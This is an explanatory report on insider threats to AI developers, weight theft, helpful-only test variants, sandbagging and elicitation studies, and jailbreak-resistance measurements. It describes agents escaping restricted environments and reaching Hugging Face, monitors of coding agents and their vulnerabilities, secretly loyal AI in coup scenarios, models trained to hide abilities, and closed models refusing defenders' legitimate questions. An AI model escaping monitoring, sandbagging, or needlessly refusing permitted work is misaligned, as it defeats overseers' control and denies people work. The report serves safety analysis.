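According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's team of six will stay at OpenAI for four months. The blogger welcomes the project but notes that it falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Outsiders with full employee access could investigate more, but each would also be another person able to misuse or leak a model. The section headings of OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* list precautions including a secure on-site environment, conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

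Contractors' access varies with their contracts. A company that hosts a model for its developer may control the computers the model runs on, and a firm that supplies testers may have logins to several unreleased models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since replaced, required the company to document how models running in a partner's environment would still meet its standards for preventing misuse and theft.

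### Why an employee might count as an adversary

An insider with a helpful-only model doesn't need a jailbreak, and may also have skill and computing power that most customers lack. An employee with a generous computing allowance could have a model try the same attack hundreds of times, while a customer who did that might lose their account.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that the people in charge could also be a threat, because a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many have refused. If AI systems obedient to one leader replaced them, a coup would no longer need their cooperation.

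The three researchers think that leaders of AI projects are among the people most likely to plot a coup. A chief executive could demand sole use of the company's best models, then use them to design weapons or hack into military robots already in service. The executive could also replace the human researchers with AI systems, order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her, and let that generation build the one after. If an army later bought the resulting AI, its robots might pass every safety test and still take part in a coup.

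This requires AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills like hacking and weapons research, which the researchers said was far beyond the systems of April 2025. They also thought that hiding a loyalty in a prominent model at that time would have taken a great deal of technical work and been very hard to do unnoticed.

Some of the conditions for the plot that Forethought describes are now closer to being met. In November OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra in its High tier for AI self-improvement, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI defines High as equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Fully automated research belongs to the Critical tier, so the plotters would still have to get past human colleagues.

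Executives are hard to defend against because they can change the rules. Logs deter an engineer whose boss reads them, but the boss may be able to turn off the logging. Forethought therefore recommends security that would hold even against senior executives, models that refuse to help insert secret loyalties, and sharing the strongest capabilities among several independent organisations. Its researchers accept that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections, but think government oversight would be harder to remove.

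They also expect major rival states to have some insiders in each other's leading AI projects. This worry doesn't depend on future technology, since states have long planted and recruited insiders in weapons programmes.

### Why the risk may still be low

A company knows who its employees are, can check their backgrounds before hiring them, and can fire, sue or report them if they misuse its models. Their colleagues may also notice odd requests. Most employees with access to a helpful-only model have a good job and no motive to cause a pandemic, which isn't true of all chatbot users.

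The small number of people with access also lowers the risk. As a hypothetical example, if 200 employees can use a helpful-only model and each has a one in 20,000 chance of seriously misusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 1%. If 5,000 people have the same access, the chance is about 22%. A developer that relies on few people having access therefore needs to keep that number low.

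The calculation also treats misuse as a random event. A foreign intelligence service that wants access will look for an employee who is in debt or has relatives it can threaten, or send someone to apply for a job. Having 200 people to choose from may give it 200 chances to find a weak point, and the average employee's honesty matters much less.

Monitoring is the safeguard most likely to catch a bad employee after hiring, but OpenAI designed its system mainly to catch bad behaviour by models. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes an early version in which a model reviewed what a coding agent had done after each session and sent suspicious cases to a person. The reviewing model looked for behaviour that seemed inconsistent with what the user wanted, or with internal security and compliance rules. If an engineer asks for a working attack on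 a bank and the agent writes one, the agent has done what the user wanted, so only the check against company rules could catch it.

By late October, OpenAI had expanded the system to cover all internal traffic on Codex, its coding agent, as well as every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Constantin said the new monitoring takes about 20% extra computing.

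OpenAI's monitoring system may also catch some human wrongdoing. IT之家 reports that it watches for attempts to get around security limits, remove data or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations. An employee who told an agent to copy the weights to a private server would trigger the same alert as an agent that did it unprompted. But an employee who asked a helpful-only model for a virus protocol could write down the answer from the screen without any data leaving the network.

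The argument that risk is low is therefore good when applied to ordinary employees, whose models still refuse dangerous requests and whose coding sessions OpenAI monitors. It is weaker for the few people who can use helpful-only models or access the weights. A threat model should assess those people separately, because averaging them with the rest of the staff would hide most of the risk.

### How policies and laws treat people inside

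OpenAI's 2025 framework is mostly about protecting the public from customers. A model that reaches High in biology needs safeguards against misuse "before external deployment" and strong security against theft during development. High in cybersecurity adds a requirement for large-scale internal use, but that requirement concerns misaligned models, not malicious staff. The framework covers malicious insiders only in the part about Critical models, where OpenAI says its approach must withstand bad actors "either internal or external".

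OpenAI's framework doesn't require the company to protect a High model from misuse by insiders before they start using it. This makes some sense if insiders are experts, because the High threshold in biology concerns help for novices. But many people at an AI company know far more about software than about viruses.

The rule for Critical models began to apply in September, when Astra reached that level for cybersecurity. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI's two GPT-6.2 models have also reached it. OpenAI now has to consider malicious staff when it builds safeguards for these models, but the framework doesn't specify what those safeguards should be.

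OpenAI's November article on its methods has the same emphasis on its models. The heading for the internal stage is "test alignment, closely monitor behavior", while misuse appears only in the heading for external deployment. The company has good reason to concentrate on its models, because some of them have just broken out of a test.

In California, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, "including" the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The word "including" means the requirement could also extend to misuse by staff. OpenAI's framework under this law has a narrower scope. It covers externally deployed models, and covers models used only internally "in some cases", for risks that come from circumventing oversight. That description clearly includes a scheming model, but it mostly excludes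 an employee who misuses an obedient model, unless the employee also evades the company's controls.

SB 53 also requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. Its incident-reporting rule is weaker, because the provision on weight theft requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury.

The EU's Code of Practice deals with insiders more directly. Developers that sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outside groups. The Code exempts models less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing them.

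In 2025, Anthropic was unusually explicit about which insiders its security standard did not cover. The ASL-3 standard applied to models that could help novices make weapons. Among insider threats, it covered only what Anthropic called basic insider risk, meaning theft by people with no permanent or temporary access to the systems that process the weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who had such access or could request it, and insiders working for a state.

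So the standard covered theft by the employees least able to commit it, but not by those whose jobs involve handling the weights. Anthropic was open about this and said it was working on better protection. Stopping theft by these employees is hard for any company. But a claim that a model has "protection against insiders" may not cover the insiders with the most access.

### Stolen weights and RAND's classes of attacker

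*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND Corporation report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, sorts attackers into five classes by capability. It defines five matching security levels, so a company at level 3 can probably stop attackers up to class 3.

Anthropic's policy cites the RAND report as guidance but uses its own list of attackers. The table compares that list with RAND's classes.

| RAND's class | Who is in it | Did Anthropic's 2025 standard cover them? |
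|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Yes |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Yes |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Syndicates, yes; insiders only if they can't reach the systems that process weights |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations on ordinary operations | Only broad campaigns that don't target Anthropic |
| 5 | The most capable states on their highest priorities | No |

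Anthropic also excluded about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop new kinds of attack. It expected further testing to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase the excluded groups' ability to do harm. That is plausible for a model that helps a biology graduate make a known weapon, because a state weapons programme already employs better biologists.

The reasoning has two weaknesses. A state that steals a model can pass it on or lose it to another thief, and the novices would then have it. And by June 2026 Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced adversaries, which include some of the groups that the 2025 standard left out. A developer that has reached this conclusion can't argue that states gain nothing from theft.

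OpenAI says it protects unreleased weights by encrypting the files, monitoring access continuously, keeping detailed logs, and requiring several people to approve access. These precautions are sensible, but OpenAI doesn't say which attackers they are meant to stop, so readers can't place the company on RAND's scale. The same measures might stop a criminal gang but fail against a state that has recruited two of the approvers.

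A thief with the weights can do whatever people do with open-weight models, and can also develop jailbreaks on the copy. Those jailbreaks may also work on the public product, and the developer would not see the failed attempts through its monitoring.

Unlike publication, theft doesn't necessarily give everyone access to the model. A spy agency would probably keep a stolen model secret, while a criminal might sell copies and a protester might post it online. A state can easily get the hardware needed to run a very large model, but an individual may not be able to. The loss shrinks over time, because the best downloadable models are only months behind the leading closed ones.

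People with authorised access have leaked models. In January 2024 a language model of unclear origin appeared online. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of an early-access customer. The model wasn't especially dangerous, but the leak meant that a hacker could get it without breaking in.

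In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI technology. They said he had pasted material into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The files concerned chips and data centres, not model weights, which are much larger than a folder of PDFs. But the case shows how an insider can learn what a company's monitoring detects and use a method it misses.

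### How the test changes

A test of what an insider could do should use expert testers and give them the helpful-only model, the company's own tools and a realistic amount of computing power. Testing biology graduates with a chatbot account would not show what an engineer who has spent two years running hacking evaluations could do.

Testers also have to consider what the insider could already do. An experienced security engineer can write attacks without help, so a successful attack is little evidence of the model's contribution unless the testers know how long the same person would have taken with the public product. The model may still add a lot if it lets one engineer do the work of thirty. In biology, an expert may gain nothing from textbook answers but much more from help with a new design, so the thresholds written for experts are the relevant ones.

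Suppose a developer is worried about someone on its hacking evaluation team. It could ask experienced outside engineers to spend a month attacking a copy of a hospital network with the same model and tools as that team. A comparison group of similar engineers would have the same time and tools but only the public product. The difference between the groups' results would show the insider's gain from unrestricted access.

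The company also needs to test whether it would catch an insider. A few authorised employees could try to misuse a model or smuggle out a harmless file the size of the weights, without warning the monitoring staff. OpenAI has run a similar test on models. The Tribune reports that in a simulation of the Hugging Face breach, the new monitors alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the point at which they had reached Hugging Face's systems. When a model actually got onto the internet in September, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

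A person who knows about the monitors can plan around them. METR and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's systems and found several vulnerabilities, according to РБК-Украина's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*. A test of safeguards against insiders should include someone who has worked on the monitoring, because the adversary might have too.

To assess the risk from a weight thief, the developer can use the worst-case test for open weights, with a budget that matches the thief's. A class 3 gang might remove the model's refusals and run it on rented chips. A state could add expert data and months of further training. The testers should report which kind of thief they imitated.

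### Whether helpful-only models add to the danger

The helpful-only variant that testers need is itself a target for theft and misuse. Anyone seeking dangerous answers would prefer it to the ordinary model, and it exists only because the company wanted to measure the danger. Critics could fairly ask whether the measurement is worth that risk.

A variant of the model without refusals adds little for a thief who can steal either version's weights, because anyone able to steal a leading model's weights could probably train the refusals away. It is more useful to an insider who can send prompts but can't retrain the model, because that person would otherwise need a jailbreak, which might not work.

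Variants with dangerous extra training pose a different theft risk. OpenAI trained a copy of gpt-oss in biology and hacking that most thieves would have struggled to build themselves. That experiment was reasonable because the company was about to publish the original model's weights, but the same training on a much stronger closed model could produce the most dangerous file the company holds.

Developers can reduce this risk and still run the test by keeping the variant on an isolated network, giving only named people access for a few weeks, and deleting it afterward. Outside testers can send it requests without holding the weights. Some of these methods are already in use for other reasons. РБК-Украина reports that OpenAI temporarily isolated an internal prototype, encrypted its weights and restricted access to it. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave a single-purpose isolated network as an example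 of a stopgap for a model whose full security wasn't ready.

Test transcripts need the same protection as the weights. If a helpful-only model gives testers a working protocol for growing a virus, the record of that answer is dangerous even if the model is deleted. It is also far smaller than the weights, so a tester could smuggle it out more easily.

How much risk to accept depends on what the developer still needs to learn. If nobody knows whether a model can help novices make a weapon, skipping the test could mean giving every customer a dangerous model, and the risk of keeping a closely guarded variant for a few weeks is small by comparison. If the developer already treats the model as dangerous and has safeguards in place, repeating that test will probably change nothing. The variant is then worth building only to test for the next threshold or to check that the filters catch what an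 obedient model would write.

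## Whether removing refusals reveals what a model can do

A helpful-only variant is worth building and guarding only if its scores come close to what the model can do. Testers who rely on one assume that refusals are the main reason a finished model scores below its best. This assumption seems about right for factual knowledge in ordinary open-weight models. But a model can also fail to show its abilities for other reasons, and removing refusals can damage the model.

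### How refusals distort a score

Bowen and colleagues define a refusal as an uninformative reply to a request, whether from the model itself or from a classifier that sends an automatic message. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 virology questions right and 10 wrong, and refuses the other 30. Software that counts refusals as wrong answers gives a score of 60%, while software that skips them gives 60 out of 70, or 86%. Without refusals, the model could score anything from 60% to 90%. It probably refused the most dangerous questions, so its accuracy on the questions it answered is a poor predictor of its accuracy on the rest.

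Refusals obscure a model's abilities more on long tasks. A model that completes 19 steps of an attack on a practice network and refuses the twentieth may score zero, the same as a model that never found the first computer.

Partial refusals are harder to spot because the model appears to answer. It may describe a laboratory method in general terms, leave out a temperature, or suggest consulting a professional. Software that searches for phrases like "I can't help with that" will miss these answers, and even an expert may be unable to tell from one answer whether the model withheld the temperature or was unable to provide it. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check whether a low score reflects limited ability, refusal or deliberate underperformance. It adds that very uneven results on similar tasks can indicate a problem with the test.

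Testers can avoid some of this by asking questions that models rarely refuse. Bowen and colleagues used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that cover weapons-relevant knowledge but are harmless enough that models almost always answer them. They then had a model rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter labelled unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with about half of these, while its o1 complied with 10 to 15%. Yet both models answered 70 to 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. A tester who sent only the open requests could easily have concluded that o1 knew much less chemistry than GPT-4o.

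The method works for facts that fit into a multiple-choice question. It can't show whether a model could guide someone through a month of failed experiments. Testing that requires a variant that will keep answering.

Readers also need to know how often the modified model still refuses. A label like "low-refusal" could describe a model that declines 2% of the questions in a test or 20%. In the first case, refusals could have lowered the score by at most two percentage points, and in the second by as many as 20. To make this clear, developers could report the refusal rate beside each score.

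### How developers make a helpful-only variant

A developer can copy the model before refusal training and train the copy only to follow instructions. The developer can also fine-tune the finished model on dangerous requests paired with full answers, or edit its weights directly so that it no longer refuses.

The early copy may be weaker than the product because it missed later training, such as in using tools or working through long problems. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers are trying to test nearby snapshots and use automated measurements to confirm that later training hasn't changed the model much. The Forum considers these techniques unreliable so far, so developers make cautious assumptions about how much a model could improve between snapshots.

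Fine-tuning the finished model avoids the problem of missing training but can lower the quality of its answers. It may also remove only the obvious refusals. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that if developers train a model only against explicit refusals, it may learn to underperform quietly. A model that no longer declines a question about nerve agents might instead give a vague or wrong answer, which developers would miss if they only counted refusals.

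A helpful-only variant can also be more capable than the product. According to the Forum, some developers give theirs additional training in the dangerous field to account for adversaries who might do the same. That makes sense for a model whose weights might leak, but the resulting score then reflects the added training as well as the absence of refusals.

Under Bowen and colleagues' definition, a model without safeguards should do at least as well as the finished model on uncontroversial subjects, where neither refuses. Comparing their scores on such subjects is therefore a useful check. If the finished model gets 80% on a harmless chemistry exam and the one without safeguards gets 70%, something has damaged the second model, and its score on dangerous chemistry is probably too low as well.

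### The Safety Gap Toolkit

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, measured the effect of removing refusals from open models of different sizes. Their published software strips a model's safeguards and compares the model before and after. They tested five of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and repeated the tests on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family.

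The researchers removed refusals in two ways. They fine-tuned models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, and they used refusal ablation, which needs no training. Ablation finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with refusing, then edits the weights so that the model can't produce it. Their hardware couldn't run ablation on the 405-billion-parameter model, so they only fine-tuned that one, using a compressed copy. They also fine-tuned copies on 50 or 1,000 harmless examples, to imitate a customer who weakens a model's refusals by accident.

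They measured each model's knowledge using multiple-choice biology questions and its compliance using a set of openly dangerous requests. They took the option from A to D with the highest probability as the model's answer, even if the model would most likely have refused, so refusals couldn't lower the knowledge score.

Scores on the knowledge questions rose with model size, from about 55% correct for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed them. But it greatly increased compliance with dangerous requests, from fewer than 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95% for the versions without safeguards. The original 70-billion-parameter model was an exception, since it already complied much more often than the others.

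Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the share of answers a model knows by the share of requests it complies with to estimate its "effective dangerous capability". If a small model knows 55% of the answers and a large one knows 85%, and both comply with 5% of requests, their scores are about 0.03 and 0.04. If both comply with 95%, the scores are about 0.52 and 0.81. A tester who looked only at the released models would see almost no difference between the smallest and the largest.

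The researchers acknowledge that the product is a rough measure. The knowledge questions are harmless, so the score will be too high if a model is worse at answering dangerous ones. The product is probably most misleading for the small models. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on these biology questions, so the smallest model's 55% may reflect little real knowledge. If so, the difference between small and large models is bigger than the product suggests.

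The researchers also asked each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had another model grade the replies. The fine-tuned versions typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals, with the larger models losing less. The versions with refusal ablation did about as well as the originals. The multiple-choice results showed none of this damage, so a developer could make a helpful-only variant by fine-tuning, confirm that it still knew the facts, and not notice that its written answers had become worse. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), FAR.AI's shorter account of the work, adds that the small datasets may not bring out everything a model can do.

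The Llama results support using helpful-only models to test for knowledge that only refusals conceal. But the Llama models had fairly simple safeguards, and the researchers don't know how large the gap would be for models designed to resist tampering.

### Models with a deliberately hidden ability

Researchers need a model with a known hidden ability to find out whether a test can reveal one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do their best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the result with the model's score with it.

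A model can possess an ability without exhibiting it. It exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across a typical range of questions. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself, would make it give such answers. A reasonable prompt could ask a model to translate French like a professional, but it couldn't include a French dictionary. Showing that a model lacks an ability is difficult because nobody can try every reasonable prompt.

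Greenblatt and colleagues hid models' abilities in coding, mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. Most of the models had about 7 billion parameters. For tasks that required long answers, fine-tuning on a single correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. In mathematics, training on problems from one topic also recovered hidden ability in the others.

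The quality of the examples mattered greatly. When the researchers trained the locked model on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, it outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed well below its own unlocked level, however many examples it saw. They note that this weakens one of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier Claude. Even with good examples, the locked model's score on explaining faults in code stayed well below its unlocked score.

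The researchers then assumed that testers had no good examples but could recognise a correct answer. They used forms of reinforcement learning that rewarded the locked model for correct answers. This recovered most of the ability in coding and in explaining faults, but much less in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak at it that there were hardly any correct answers to reward. When they trained a model to produce random text unless given the password, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

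These models may be easier to unlock than a model that came to hide an ability in some other way, because Greenblatt and colleagues trained them to be good at the hidden task just before locking them. In a small experiment, models that had the lock from the beginning of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. The researchers also didn't try to imitate a developer who deliberately hides abilities from auditors.

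### When removing refusals recovers nothing

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested the same idea as a contest. One team prepared three honest models and two that were sandbagging, meaning they hid abilities. The team also gave two of the honest models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse a second team that had to work out which models were sandbagging.

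The team that hid the abilities trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to imitate a smaller one. One version, Cedar, did this on many kinds of test, while another, Oak, did it only on hacking challenges. The table shows how well four methods recovered the hidden abilities. The researchers ran some of the recovery tests after the contest, when they knew which models were which.

| What the testers did | Cedar | Oak, on hacking challenges |
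|---|---|---|
| Tried many different prompts | Gained less than some honest models did | Gained 8 percentage points |
| Trained the model not to refuse harmful requests | No gain | No gain |
| Trained it on one correct answer from the same test | Did better than it did with the password | Gained about 35 points |
| Trained it on one correct answer from a different test | Usually gained a lot | Almost no gain |

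Training the models not to refuse cut refusals almost to zero, but no model's scores improved, and most models' scores fell. Cedar and Oak had never refused the test questions. They had given the kind of wrong answers that a weaker model would give, so removing refusals did not address the cause of their low scores.

Earlier studies were more successful. Taylor and colleagues note that Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) recovered hidden abilities from password-locked models by training them not to refuse, and also by fine-tuning them on a few correct answers. These earlier studies often trained models on requests much closer to the test questions, which may explain the difference. If so, part of the benefit came from practice on the subject. The auditing game suggests that training on general harmful requests isn't enough to recover hidden abilities.

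The investigators did badly even with these methods. In the first round, when they could not train the models, they spent 160 hours, classified one of the five models correctly, and named Cedar as the only one fit for release. They were also more than 90% confident that Yew was sandbagging, but its low scores reflected its real ability. Yew was a small Llama model that the other team had made look larger by adding layers that did nothing. When the investigators could train the models, they identified Cedar but still classified only two of the five correctly.

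Real models may not hide abilities this well. Taylor and colleagues trained theirs specifically to do it, and think it unlikely that today's models could do so undetectably without such training. A model might also be harder to unlock than these were. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, found password-locked models easy to unlock, but a model they trained to resist elicitation held back far more.

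### What fine-tuning adds, and why the result is a lower bound

Fine-tuning on a task can bring out an ability the model already had or teach it a new one. OpenAI did some of both when it trained gpt-oss to search the web and gave it expert biology material.

Testers often can't tell whether training has unlocked an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. Oak gained about 35 points from training on one example, although the password raised its score by only 13, so the training must have done more than unlock hidden ability. Baobab, a model in the same contest that wasn't hiding any ability, gained 10 points on difficult science questions from the same kind of training. Almost every model learned to play perfect noughts and crosses from a single game, because the computer opponent always made the same moves and the model could repeat the winning ones.

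An adversary who can fine-tune a model has little reason to care whether fine-tuning recovers a capability or teaches a new one, since either way they end up with the better model. The difference matters for someone with an ordinary account, who can only prompt the product. It also matters if the training material contains the test answers, as it did in noughts and crosses. Testers should check a fine-tuned model on questions different enough from the training material that memorising it doesn't help.

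With that precaution, a good result shows that the model can do the task. Developers treat a bad result as only a lower bound on the model's ability, because other prompts, tools or examples might have drawn out more. The experiments on hidden ability give this view some support, because testers who had stopped after prompting, or after removing refusals, would have reported that Cedar was as weak as the small model it imitated.

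A sensible tester therefore tries several methods and reports the best result, but the best of many noisy results makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question on a 100-question test correctly, and the testers try 20 prompts that make no difference. The best of the 20 will probably score around 59%. Taylor and colleagues' investigators took a similar risk when they trained on one example many times and kept the stage with the largest gain. Running the winning method again on new questions would remove most of the error.

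The Frontier Model Forum suggests sorting failures by cause before treating them as evidence of safety. Testers can fix a badly written prompt or a broken tool and try again. A particular adversary might sometimes overcome some of the other limits, and only the rest are real barriers. The Forum also suggests giving results an expiry date.

### What a tester may claim

A tester who gets dangerous help by prompting the deployed model can conclude that customers can get it too. If the model refuses, the tester learns how the product behaves but little about what the underlying model knows. Questions that models rarely refuse can reveal some of that knowledge, as they did for o1.

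With a helpful-only variant, the tester can say how well the model does when it answers instead of refusing, if the report gives the refusal rate on that test, the model snapshot tested, and a comparison with the product on harmless work. If refusals are near zero and the harmless scores match, a low score on dangerous work is unlikely to come from refusals or from damage done by removing them. Even then, the tester can't claim that the ability is absent, only that it didn't appear when people asked directly, with the tools and number of attempts they used.

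The strongest evidence that a model can't do a task is that it still fails new questions of the same kind after testers fine-tune it on good examples. Hidden ability is then a much less likely explanation. This evidence doesn't extend to other tasks, since Oak kept hiding its hacking ability after investigators trained it on something else. A high score after fine-tuning also doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get from the product.

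The claim also depends on having good examples, which are hardest to get for the most dangerous tasks. Testers can write a correct answer to a coding problem and check it in seconds. But for designing a new pathogen, they have no proven answer to train on and no safe way to check what the model produces, so neither fine-tuning on examples nor reinforcement learning works well. A developer who claims that its model can't help with such a task has to rely on tests of easier, related tasks, and on experts' judgement that a model that fails at those would also fail at the real one.

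## How well safeguards hold against people trying to get past them

A developer that relies on the safeguards argument needs to know how hard its safeguards are to get past. Researchers have measured this in hours of expert work, in dollars, and in the share of dangerous requests that a product answers. The results vary widely between products and subjects.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has a team that tries to get past the safeguards of leading models. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* describes an early round of testing in which four models gave harmful answers in 90 to 100% of cases when the testers repeated the same basic attacks five times.

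The best safeguards now take far more work to get past. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for certain kinds of malicious request, the later model's safeguards took 40 times as much expert effort to beat. Davies (2025), who leads the Institute's team, gives the times in *State of Jailbreaks* as about 10 minutes and 7 hours. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes these as the times needed to find a universal jailbreak. But the team has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

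The time needed to get past safeguards also depends on what the attacker wants. On one model, the testers needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes to get other kinds of harmful answers. Davies attributes this difference to companies' investment in safeguards against a narrow set of requests. A developer that publishes only its biology figure therefore tells readers little about how the same model would handle requests for help with harassment or fraud.

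Safeguards do not get stronger just because models become more capable. Davies found that scores on general ability tests accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the team had recently got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. That is close to the earlier seven hours, but the two figures may concern different subjects and standards of success, so they don't show that progress has stalled.

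For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, the research group behind the Safety Gap Toolkit, tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Breaking the safeguards on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack tried, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either that would cost less than an estimated $14,000.

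It is hard to estimate how long a novice would need to get past a safeguard from how long a professional took. The institute's testers do this for a living and build their own software, so someone with no experience might need weeks, or might never succeed. If a working bypass is for sale, though, they need only enough money to buy it.

### What a plain request gets

Many adversaries will start by just asking a model for help. In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published a survey of how 134 models responded to requests that a terrorist might make. The National reports that the researchers put 627 prompts to the models. According to Infobae's *Un informe revela que solo 2 de 134 modelos de IA superaron* (2026), these were just over 200 requests, each asked in three versions, in which the user openly claimed to be a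 terrorist, presented the activity as clandestine, or claimed to be a safety researcher.

CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes a test of 134 models. A model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100 on how consistently it refused, with more serious subjects given more weight. Of the models tested, 81 failed and another 51 gave some useful help. The other two passed provisionally, and LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that both were Anthropic's.

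The rule is strict. If 300 of the requests concerned mass-casualty subjects, a model with a one-in-300 chance of fully answering each of them would have about a 63% chance of failing. The rule is reasonable for an attack in which one full answer might be enough, but it puts a model that answered fully only once in the same group as one that helps freely. Two other counts separate these models better. LBC reports that 41 models gave at least four answers that a terrorist could use without further information, and that 24 gave a complete answer to a user who had openly claimed to be a terrorist.

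Self-described terrorists got a usable answer in just under 2% of cases and self-described safety researchers in 16.9%, with no proof required of either. Adam Hadley, the group's founder, said a model that behaves this way "has been made polite." Some self-described researchers are telling the truth, so developers have a reason to let models answer them. But a model can't check who is typing, which is one argument for vetted access. A threat model should use the higher figure, because an adversary can pose as a researcher.

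All 13 models that had been stripped of safeguards failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 with its safeguards and about 3 without them. In 2024, stripped copies of new open-weight models took more than 24 days on average to appear online, and they now take less than three, according to ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*. In late September, Hugging Face, the largest public store of models, hosted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards.

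Sources disagree about how open and closed models compared before anyone removed their safeguards. CBS News reports similar scores, while ENTER.CO says that closed models did better on average. The survey doesn't capture the 15-fold difference that Davies measured, because it counts answers to plain requests and not the work needed to break a model. An open model can refuse a self-described terrorist as reliably as a closed one, but someone can remove its safeguards in a few minutes.

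Tech Against Terrorism warns that its test measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether a person could act on it. This limitation matters most for models with their safeguards removed, because a small model from 2024 may answer everything and get much of it wrong. Jin and colleagues' product tests showed that an answer rate can be a poor guide to how useful the answers are. Tech Against Terrorism also found no evidence of terrorists or extremist groups using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot.

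Hugging Face objects that a model stripped of its safeguards isn't necessarily harmful. Its staff used Chinese open-weight models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, after leading closed models had misclassified their questions as an attack and refused to answer. This is a good reason to keep such models available to defenders, but the models remain just as useful to attackers.

The survey's figures also depend on its questions. In a July pilot with 27 models and almost 2,500 prompts, Tech Against Terrorism found that about a third of answers gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. It also found that 15% of responses began with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway. The October rates are lower, but the group had changed its requests and tested many more models, so the difference is weak evidence that safeguards improved over the summer.

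### What novices ran into

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use only the internet. Others also had several commercial models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and could compare the models' answers. Ten of the 57 participants came from fields such as English and film, and the rest had science or engineering backgrounds and could program.

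The models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers reported that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards, and they conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce this kind of use.

The 89.6% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study did not ask participants about safeguards. After each task, they wrote notes guided by prompts, such as when the model had been unhelpful or frustrating, and software that included language models sorted the notes by theme. A person who met a refusal, rephrased the question and did not mention it in their notes would count as having had no difficulty.

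About a quarter of the participants with models mentioned a refusal at least once. But the software also found mentions of refusals in the notes of 22% of the participants without models, so it must be picking up something else as well. The published percentages fit a total of 77, which is more than the number of people in the study, so some people were probably counted more than once.

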